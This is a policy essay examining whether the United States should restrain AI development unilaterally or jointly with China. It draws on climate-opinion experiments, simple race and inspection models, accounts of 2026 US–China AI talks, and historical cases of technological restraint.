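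Individual answers varied more than the average suggests. Fifty-five per cent of respondents gave the same answer in every situation, and 23 per cent consistently wanted to follow other countries' example. Another 5 per cent wanted to do the opposite, and some of these explained that America should burn less to make up for countries that burn more. In the average, their answers partly offset those of people who wanted to burn more because others did.

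Every respondent saw all five situations instead of being randomised into groups, so anyone who wanted to appear principled could easily keep their answers the same. Democrats also outnumbered Republicans by about two to one, but similar shares of each party never changed their answer (53 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats).

People can refuse to copy polluters and still want to punish them. Many people supported economic sanctions against polluting countries, or shaming them in international forums, especially if those countries were violating a treaty. The American majorities that support both stricter AI rules and export controls may be reasoning in a similar way.

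### What happens when people hear that acting alone won't work

Takemura's *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action* describes an experiment in which Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer tested a message much closer to "others will do it anyway" on about 1,200 people each in the United States and India. Some Americans read that many experts say the United States produces only a fifth of the world's carbon emissions, so it can't solve global warming alone. Support for acting alone was 60 per cent among them, compared with 72 per cent without the message. In India, the message lowered support only from 60 to 58 per cent.

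Bernauer was surprised by how many people would act regardless of others, and a majority of Americans still wanted to go ahead. But the message reduced the number of Americans who supported the policy by a sixth, to below 65 per cent, even though it was only a sentence or two long and most of them had probably heard it before.

In *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016) gave similar messages to people in China. One message said that China produces only around 29 per cent of the world's emissions and can't solve the problem unless others act. Another said that if China cut its emissions and others did not, Chinese businesses would become less competitive and jobs might be lost. Neither message had a statistically significant effect on support for China acting alone.

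Both estimates were fairly large and negative, however, and the study was too small to support strong conclusions. It had 1,032 usable answers across nine versions of the question, or about 115 per version. If about 60 per cent of each group supported acting alone, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a drop as large as the American one. The researchers also recruited participants through social media, and most were young and university-educated. They may have supported climate action too firmly for a short text to change their views.

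These experiments show how easily people in different countries can use the same argument. An American can truthfully say that most emissions come from other countries, including China, and a Chinese citizen can say the same of other countries, including the United States. If both publics find this convincing, each will wait for the other to cut emissions.

### When other countries break their promises

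The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own targets, so it could collapse if people stop supporting it when other countries miss theirs. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this on 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Some participants, chosen at random, learned how their own country's coal consumption compared with that of other countries. All then chose five times between two possible climate agreements, which differed in cost, legal force, membership and other features.

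The researchers conclude that other countries' failures do not substantively reduce support. Yet in one comparison, news that Britain was burning more coal made people 12 percentage points less likely to accept the most popular agreement. The researchers discount this fall because the chance of acceptance stayed above 75 per cent. That is a fair reason to think the agreement would survive a vote, but the fall is as large as the one Bernauer and Gampfer found in the United States.

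Another limitation is that participants had to pick one of two agreements, so someone who thought every climate agreement was useless would still have picked one. The experiment is better at showing what kind of agreement people want. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became more supportive of including China and of making the agreement legally binding. Bad news about a rival can evidently make people want to bind it rather than give up on agreements.

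Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) reached a more qualified conclusion in a later paper, *Domestic provision of global public goods*. Americans and Chinese supported more action at home when they learned that other countries were cutting emissions. Their response to rising emissions abroad depended on which country was responsible and on their own country's record.

| Study | Participants | What they read or imagined about other countries | Result |
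|---|---|---|---|
| Tingley and Tomz | 708 Americans | Others make large cuts | Average score rises from 53 to above 70 |
| Tingley and Tomz | 708 Americans | Others burn more | No fall in average score |
| Bernauer and Gampfer, reported by Takemura | About 1,200 Americans | America can't solve the problem alone | Support for acting alone 72% without the message, 60% with it |
| Bernauer and Gampfer, reported by Takemura | About 1,200 Indians | A similar message about India | 60% without it, 58% with it |
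| Bernauer and colleagues | 1,032 Chinese | China can't solve the problem alone, or would lose business | No significant effect |
| Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer | 3,000 Chinese and 3,007 Americans | Others burn more coal | Falls of up to about 12 points, but the best-liked agreement stays popular |

Good news about others helps in all the studies. The results for bad news differ, partly because the studies test different things. People who imagine other countries burning more coal may feel that their own restraint matters more. Telling people that their country's efforts can't solve the problem directly challenges their belief that those efforts will help (response efficacy), and it weakened that belief in some people in the United States.

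### Is free riding what holds countries back?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that scholars had put too much weight on free riding. In their view, governments adopt climate policies whether or not other countries do, and with or without a treaty to discourage free riders. They attributed these decisions mostly to conflict within each country between groups that would gain from a policy and groups that would lose, such as coal companies and their workers.

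A politician may still talk about free riders, because "China won't cut its emissions" sounds better than "this would hurt a company in my district". Outsiders can't easily tell the two accounts apart, since both predict that a government facing strong opposition will do little. The surveys fit Aklin and Mildenberger's view fairly well, because if most citizens would act regardless of China, reluctance to act without China can't explain much of the delay.

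Steffen Kallbekken, a climate researcher who was not involved in Bernauer and Gampfer's study, told Takemura that what is politically feasible depends on industry as well as the public. Companies often resist rules that their foreign competitors don't face. The race narrative could therefore block AI regulation by giving legislators a respectable reason to side with companies, even if it didn't change most voters' opinions.

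People still care about agreements. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reports experiments in which Americans supported policies to control emissions much more strongly if the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets are voluntary. Other surveys have found that people prefer agreements with many members to agreements with few, which is compatible with being willing for their own country to act alone.

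*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* describes three experiments, run in ten major carbon-emitting countries, on whether one government's climate pledge makes people elsewhere want more ambitious policies. Pledges did so only when they didn't depend on other countries acting. An American promise to slow AI if China does might therefore do little to win over the Chinese public, even if it is a sensible negotiating position.

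### Mistaken beliefs about what others believe

People's willingness to act can also depend on what they think others believe (their "second-order beliefs"). Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley studied these beliefs in 2019 with six surveys of ordinary people and elites in the United States and China. Every group underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. People also tended to assume that others thought as they did, so those who doubted climate change overestimated how common doubt was.

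When the researchers gave people more accurate information about what others believed, support for climate policies increased. So at least some reluctance came from being wrong about what others believed, which is much easier to correct than a disagreement about values.

The same could be true of AI. An American who wants development to slow down may not know that most Americans agree. But correcting a belief helps only if the truth is more encouraging, and someone has to establish the truth first. Polls can show what the American public thinks, but not whether Beijing would keep to an agreement, which is what the race narrative is mostly about. Even if Chinese citizens want caution, that would not bind their government.

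### How far climate is a guide to AI

Climate change and AI differ most in what happens to a country that acts alone. An American emissions cut reduces warming a little whatever China does, and can partly offset a Chinese increase, so a respondent could sensibly want America to emit less because others were emitting more. A laboratory that pauses can't offset a rival's more powerful model in this way. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a lasting advantage over all others, stopping alone could leave a country worse off than continuing. People who expect such an advantage have much more reason to make restraint conditional on other countries' restraint for AI than for emissions.

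Cutting emissions also has benefits at home, such as cleaner air. Tingley and Tomz suggest that worry about smog may be one reason Americans didn't want to burn more fuel when other countries did. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer say their focus on coal may have raised the same worry and so made people's answers depend less on what other countries did. They doubt it, though, since Americans breathe much cleaner air than the Chinese and gave broadly similar answers.

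Some AI rules have local benefits too. Protecting children from harmful chatbots is worthwhile whether or not China does it. A pause on training more powerful models would protect Americans from accidents in American laboratories, but people who think the greatest danger will come from whoever builds superintelligence first may see little benefit unless China also stops. The climate results are therefore probably a better guide to opinion about ordinary AI regulation than about a unilateral pause.

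Climate opinions have also had longer to settle. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, the share of those with an opinion who wanted to cut emissions regardless of other countries stayed between 77 and 84 per cent. Party loyalties shape what people want. Among Tingley and Tomz's respondents, 47 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans wanted a large cut in every situation. AI divides the parties less, and most people have thought about it for only a few years, so a message about rivals could move opinion further than it does on climate. In the 2024 survey of American voters, support for fast AI development rose 14 points after questions about China. That is slightly more than the fall Bernauer and Gampfer found on climate, but the 2024 survey had no comparison group.

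## When does a rival really make restraint pointless?

People who think an American pause on AI would be pointless may be right. If China would carry on and gain a decisive advantage, they are right to doubt that a pause would help, and nobody should try to talk them out of it. They are wrong if China would stop too, or if winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. So a lot depends on how dangerous superintelligence is to the country that builds it, what China wants, how large the American lead is and whether each side could catch the other cheating.

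### The argument for racing

The best general account of why restraint fails comes from Allan Dafoe, who later ran the arms-race experiment with Baobao Zhang. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that competition explains why technology can seem to follow its own path even though people make every decision about it. Countries and companies may choose whatever technology they like, but those that choose weaker weapons or less productive machines lose wars, markets and influence. The ones that remain adopted what worked, whether or not anybody wanted the overall result.

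This version of determinism is hard to dismiss as an excuse, because it identifies a cause. But it applies only when competition is fierce, the technology gives its owner a real advantage, and the competitors can't agree on rules; otherwise people have room to choose.

Amodei reasons similarly in "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. In a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, he writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world. He believes Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, while American companies are working carefully to prevent this. Even if the Chinese projects kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. On this view, a slowdown longer than the lead would put careless developers ahead.

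Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing goes further, because he treats a lead as time a country can later use for safety. A country that is two years ahead, rather than two weeks, can stop for a year when its AI becomes dangerous, so on this view people who want caution later should support moving quickly now.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to stand by while America approached superintelligence, then either accept American safety rules or lose a confrontation without doing more harm than Washington could bear. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety when the time came, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is under control. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan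 or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI, a temptation that would grow with the American lead.

Still, Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. The danger of preventive war is a reason to be wary of Aschenbrenner's plan but doesn't refute it.

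### When racing always pays

A small calculation shows what the argument for racing requires. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. A country scores 4 if it races while its rival pauses, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values. They describe a safe race, in which the winner gets a prize and keeps control of it.

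| Safe race: America's score | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America pauses | 3 | 0 |
| America races | 4 | 1 |

If China pauses, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1. If both had paused, each would have gotten 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

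In a safe race, America would do better by racing even if it were certain that China would pause, so trust in China doesn't affect whether America should pause alone. Someone who accepts these scores is right to think unilateral restraint is a mistake, but they should also want an enforceable treaty, because it would give America a score of 3 instead of 1.

### When racing endangers the racer

Now suppose racing is dangerous even for the winner, because a hurried developer may lose control of its AI. A joint pause becomes the best outcome and scores 4. Racing alone scores 2, since the winner gets the AI first but may be destroyed by it. Mutual racing still scores 1, and pausing alone still scores 0.

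| Dangerous race: America's score | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America pauses | 4 | 0 |
| America races | 2 | 1 |

America's best choice now depends on China's. If *p* is the chance that China pauses, the expected scores are:

- Pausing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Pausing is better when 4*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to 3*p* > 1. So America should pause if it thinks the chance that China will pause is more than one third.

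In this situation, talk of a race can cause one. If Americans put the chance of a Chinese pause at 40 per cent, pausing is worth 1.6 and racing 1.4, so they pause. If speeches about Chinese ambition lower their estimate to 10 per cent, pausing is worth 0.4 and racing 1.1, so they race. Chinese leaders who see America racing lower their own estimate of an American pause and race as well. Each government can then cite the other's conduct as proof that it was right, although both would have preferred that neither raced.

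Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing now, but they worry it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

The one-third threshold comes from the invented scores, and different beliefs about the race can change it a lot. A country's loss from pausing alone is how much worse off it is than if both countries raced. Its gain from a joint pause is how much better off it is than if it raced while its rival paused. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 2) with the scores above.

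| Belief about the dangerous race | Score that changes | Chance of a Chinese pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | None | More than 33% |
| Losing to China would be a catastrophe | Pausing alone falls from 0 to −3 | More than 67% |
| Winning would be fairly safe | Racing alone rises from 2 to 3 | More than 50% |
| America would notice China racing and soon resume | Pausing alone rises from 0 to 0.8 | More than 9% |
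| Superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it | Racing alone and mutual racing both fall to 0 | Any chance above zero |

People with the same opinion of China can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to fear pausing alone, because everyone would die whichever country built it. An American pause would be futile if China went ahead, but it would do no additional harm.

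Short, reversible pauses also do better than long ones in the table. A country that stops for three months, watches its rival and resumes if necessary risks much less than a country that dismantles its laboratories. Amodei gives a similar reason for letting a leading country slow down as long as it stays ahead.

### How rivalry affects safety

Countries choose whether to pause or race, and also how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the second choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and every precaution slows a team down. The winner's level of precaution, from 0 to 1, is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

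"Racing to the Precipice" finds that adding teams or enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities and their own. A team that discovers a rival just behind it has a reason to drop precautions it might otherwise have kept.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities. Each values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader is ahead by *L*, measured in the same units as precaution, and takes precaution *s*.

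- If the follower accepts defeat, it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- To overtake, it must cut its own precaution to just below *s* − *L*, and it then expects nearly *s* − *L*.
- The follower accepts defeat as long as *s* − *L* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*.

So the leader can take precaution of at most *L*/*e*, or 1 if *L*/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader takes precaution of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces that chance to 60 per cent.

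This supports Amodei and Aschenbrenner on one point, since a larger lead does increase safety. But it also suggests that speakers who defend that lead by telling Americans a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction raise enmity, which reverses some of the gain in safety.

The model is simple, and nobody can measure *L* or *e* for real countries. It also assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything and that teams can't make agreements.

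### Would the winner really win?

Whether AI resembles the safe race or the dangerous one depends mostly on the technology, and experts disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That figure isn't an estimate of catastrophe, since an AI could seek power and fail to take it from people, but it is too high for a government to assume that the winner will keep control.

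Officials may race even if they accept the danger. In a 2025 paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare the situation with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. Wang had told Trump earlier that year that America must win the AI war, so the concern isn't limited to people who dislike competition.

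Amodei considers both the possibility that China's AI escapes human control and the possibility that it obeys China. Bauschard quotes the passage where he does this, yet unfairly accuses him of contradicting himself by warning of the first and then assuming the second. A weaker part of Amodei's argument is his assumption that American companies are preventing the risks that Chinese companies would run. If American companies are only slightly more careful, an American victory is only slightly safer, and there is less reason to race for it.

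A lead in AI may also be worth less than the race narrative implies. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against attacks designed by a superintelligence. Bauschard adds that AI-driven drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as a good model. If no country can turn a lead in AI into lasting domination, a country that pauses alone loses less, and restraint makes more sense.

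### Does China want to win the same race?

Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a government racing in secret could look much the same from outside.

Chinese officials do talk about controlling AI. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to China's state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. Statements like this are weak evidence of a country's intentions, because a country that means to race has a reason to sound peaceful. In the dangerous race, it scores 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival races.

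China's conduct is more mixed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) In 2024 a Communist Party decision named AI as one of eight technologies critical to modernising China and called for AI safety oversight. But Corvino and Li (2024) point out in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* that Beijing had made no major investment in safety research.

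On this evidence, China seems to want useful and militarily powerful AI, but it isn't necessarily trying to build superintelligence first. Dafoe's argument makes that distinction less comforting, because China could end up building superintelligence by competing for markets and weapons, even if its leaders never set out to do so.

Corvino and Li also surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. The students' answers are encouraging for cooperation but less so for a pause.

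| Statement or proposal | Agree or support | Disagree or oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

Corvino and Li compare the pause result with American polls from 2023, in which between 51 and 61 per cent supported a similar pause. The Chinese students had less reason to want one, because few feared extinction. Some may also have given answers they thought the government would like, since they had to provide their account names on the messaging app WeChat to be paid. Even if their answers were sincere, students at elite universities don't decide China's policy. Still, the survey is some evidence against the idea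 that educated Chinese people see AI only as a race to win.

### How much of a lead is there to spend?

Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, so the size of that lead matters. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. On the average figure, the rule would allow about seven months of slowdown in total. A country that used all seven would have to rebuild its lead before it could slow down again. Newer models may have changed the gap since the estimate.

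A single figure for one country's lead in AI leaves out a lot. Bauschard lists a dozen areas in which a country could lead, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in ordinary institutions. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories. For military purposes, the relevant gap is what one side can do that the other can't stop.

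The gap might also close more slowly than people expect. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP story from May 2026. If much of China's progress comes from copying, Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so they would slow down too. They could still overtake America eventually, but seven months of American restraint would shorten its lead by less than seven months.

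Chips probably give the United States more room for restraint than models do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's export policy, so he had reason to call it successful. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and four days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese companies renting computing power abroad.

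Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every chip it could get. But a government preparing for decades of competition might refuse them to avoid depending on a rival that can cut off supplies. The low orders are therefore evidence against a sprint to superintelligence, but little evidence either way about a longer race.

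Export controls lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer for America to slow down. But they can also make an agreement harder to reach, because a joint pause would preserve that lead, and Beijing might see an offer to pause as a way of keeping China second.

### Could each side check the other?

An agreement would not need perfect inspections. Take the safe race, in which cheating is most tempting, and suppose that both countries have agreed to pause. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, after which both countries race and score 1. A cheat who escapes detection scores 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Keeping it is better if *q* is above one third. (That this equals the earlier threshold is a coincidence of the invented scores.)

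If inspectors caught half of all cheats, cheating would be worth 2.5 and honesty 3. This assumes inspectors would catch cheats early enough for the other country to recover. If a few undetected months could produce a lasting advantage, even a high chance of eventual detection would not be enough to deter cheating.

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors could look for. But most proposals for a pause would let companies keep running existing models, and a data centre used for that could also train a new one. Inspectors would need a way to tell the two uses apart without learning commercial and military secrets.

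Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. They also argue that, as algorithms improve, people will probably become able to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty based on counting chips might therefore work for only some years. Such a treaty would still be useful if researchers learned to control superintelligence in the meantime, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

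Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems could also help monitor arms control agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. Each government would then have to trust the monitoring system.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, which is some evidence against the claim that rivals can't cooperate. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams then discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

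When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The US promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that people can't control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

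On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

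Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Reports from Shenzhen describe their meeting but no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The governments may have counted the summit itself as the exchange, or officials may have met privately.

The meeting did produce an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on American television, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

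The next day, Trump told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin. The same week, he had told the APEC summit that America opposed "globalist" regulation of superintelligence. He may have meant both statements, since a deal between two countries isn't global regulation.

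None of this pauses or even limits the building of more powerful models. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The talks justify raising the estimate of *p* somewhat, mainly because both leaders have now publicly accepted that some AI risks are shared. A published rule with inspections would justify a much larger increase.

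The race model gives the two sides one reason to be careful about what they share. Methods for making AI safer help whoever wins, but test results that reveal how close the rival is could tempt both sides to cut corners. Sharing those results would be less risky under an agreement to pause, because inspectors would be checking that both sides kept their promises and a close rival would be less of a threat.

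### Objections to a pause that few people want

Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how people use the case against unilateral restraint to argue against mutual restraint. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that both sides can check. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally because China would race ahead. The supporter repeatedly explains that the proposal is for both countries, but the opponent keeps giving the same answer.

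The reply is mistaken even if everything it claims about China is true. In the safe race, America gets 0 if it pauses alone and 3 if it and China both pause. Showing that America would be foolish to pause alone has no bearing on whether it should seek a joint pause.

Alexander writes that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". He quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty". He also quotes the researcher David Krueger, whose plan has company leaders agree to a conditional pause before the American and Chinese governments do. Krueger says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down.

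Alexander invented the opponent, so the dialogue isn't evidence of how often real people make this mistake. Some calls for a pause also leave China out. After Wang published his essay on superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She may assume that a treaty would follow, but Congress can't make laws for Chinese companies. An opponent who worries about a pause only in America hasn't misunderstood her. Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium also makes sense if he was talking about an American law.

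Alexander's supporter also raises better objections than the opponent does. China might refuse to negotiate, or it might sign an agreement and then cheat. A pause would delay AI's benefits, and a carefully limited pause could turn into a much broader one. The supporter answers some of these objections by proposing inspections of data centres in both countries, agreed conditions for ending the pause, and permission to keep running existing AI.

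The supporter argues that China would negotiate because it is losing and so has the stronger incentive to pause. That holds if Beijing expects to stay behind, but if it expects to catch up, a pause would take away its chance, and it might demand access to chips in return. Washington would then have to give up part of the advantage that makes Beijing willing to talk.

A sceptic could also argue that China would find it easier to cheat than America. American companies have employees who talk to journalists and shareholders who can sue, and legislators can hold hearings about them. A secret Chinese project would face fewer of these obstacles. Equal inspection rights would then leave America more exposed to cheating, and the agreement would need stricter checks than one between two open societies.

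Negotiating a treaty is also risky. American companies might slow down because they expect a deal, and if talks dragged on, the United States could end up pausing alone, which almost nobody had asked for. This risk would be smaller if the United States took each step only when China took a matching one, but that would also give either government an easy way to stall.

These objections are rational grounds for doubting a particular treaty, but they don't apply equally to every kind of cooperation. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if plans to restrict AI fail, because it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. So even an American who is certain that China will cheat on any pause has a reason to want Chinese engineers to have good safety methods, as long as those methods don't also make China's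 AI much more powerful.

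## Has humanity held back powerful technologies before?

Governments, scientists and companies have held back powerful technologies many times, usually by delaying or limiting them and seldom by giving them up for good. The record refutes the claim that nothing can slow a valuable technology. It is much weaker evidence that people could stop superintelligence permanently, because the clearest successes involved technologies that were worth less than AI or had good substitutes.

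### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which states that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that funding can change which capabilities come first, but that a neglected technology keeps getting easier to develop as scientific tools and understanding improve, until "even a tiny effort will succeed".

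The history of AI fits this fairly well. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas suggests in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that early investment in other approaches may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades. Neural networks advanced quickly once researchers could train them on graphics chips developed for video games. Similar help from neighbouring fields could undermine an attempt to hold back superintelligence permanently.

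The conjecture still leaves far more room for choice than the inevitability narrative does. It gives no date, so it is compatible with a delay of 200 years. It also doesn't imply that people will use whatever they are able to build. And Bostrom accepts that it could be false, either because some capability stays out of reach however long people try, or because people never develop something they could have. Campaigners for a permanent ban hope that superintelligence will be something people could develop but never do.

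No record of restraint can refute the conjecture, because it sets no deadline. If nobody has cloned a human being by 2100, a believer can answer that somebody will by 2300. For the same reason, the conjecture is little help in judging what a government could achieve in the next twenty years.

*Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that policy can greatly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept this and still support a pause, because it matters a great deal whether people learn to control such a system before or after they build it.

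### What counts as restraint?

Writers who say that restraint is common define it in different ways. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defines it broadly, to include a general fall in AI funding, a shift of researchers towards less dangerous projects, and a halt to some kinds of work until people can be confident that they are safe. She also lists valuable technologies that she thinks safety or ethical concerns have slowed drastically, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

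Grace adds that useful inventions can wait a long time even if nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The delay is good evidence that demand doesn't immediately produce every invention, but it doesn't show that people held the technology back, and penicillin was eventually developed.

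AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops an unprofitable product and an army that rejects a weapon because it might kill the army's own soldiers.

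Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has investigated three cases. The most striking is a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the annual direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion and the annual benefit by mid-century at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. No large country has done it. Most climate scientists oppose research into it, which makes funding scarce, and environmental groups have campaigned against particular experiments.

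The other two cases are nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not running such trials for covid-19 cost trillions of dollars and led to 100,000 or more deaths.

These figures overstate how tempting the technologies were. Faster vaccines would have been worth a great deal to society, but Pfizer and Moderna could have kept only a little of that value. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the sum at stake for the people deciding may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so their temptation is stronger.

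Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. His essay also includes cases that don't fit this definition. For example, he lists the flying shuttle as a delayed technology, but weavers did without it for five thousand years apparently because nobody thought of it. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to the masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel much further without stopping.

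Another of his examples is more relevant here. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A false belief that AI is unstoppable could hold back regulation in the same way.

To keep these cases apart, it helps to sort them by what people actually gave up.

- *Delay* means that people develop or adopt a technology later than they could have.
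- *Limitation* means that the technology exists, but people restrict who has it, how much of it there is or what it is for.
- *Abandonment* means that people give it up with no plan to return.

A single clear case of delay is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot be slowed, but it does not show that nobody will ever build superintelligence. Even after a technology has been abandoned, somebody may take it up again.

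### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto or open its territory to the inspections Baruch proposed. The plan was never adopted, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

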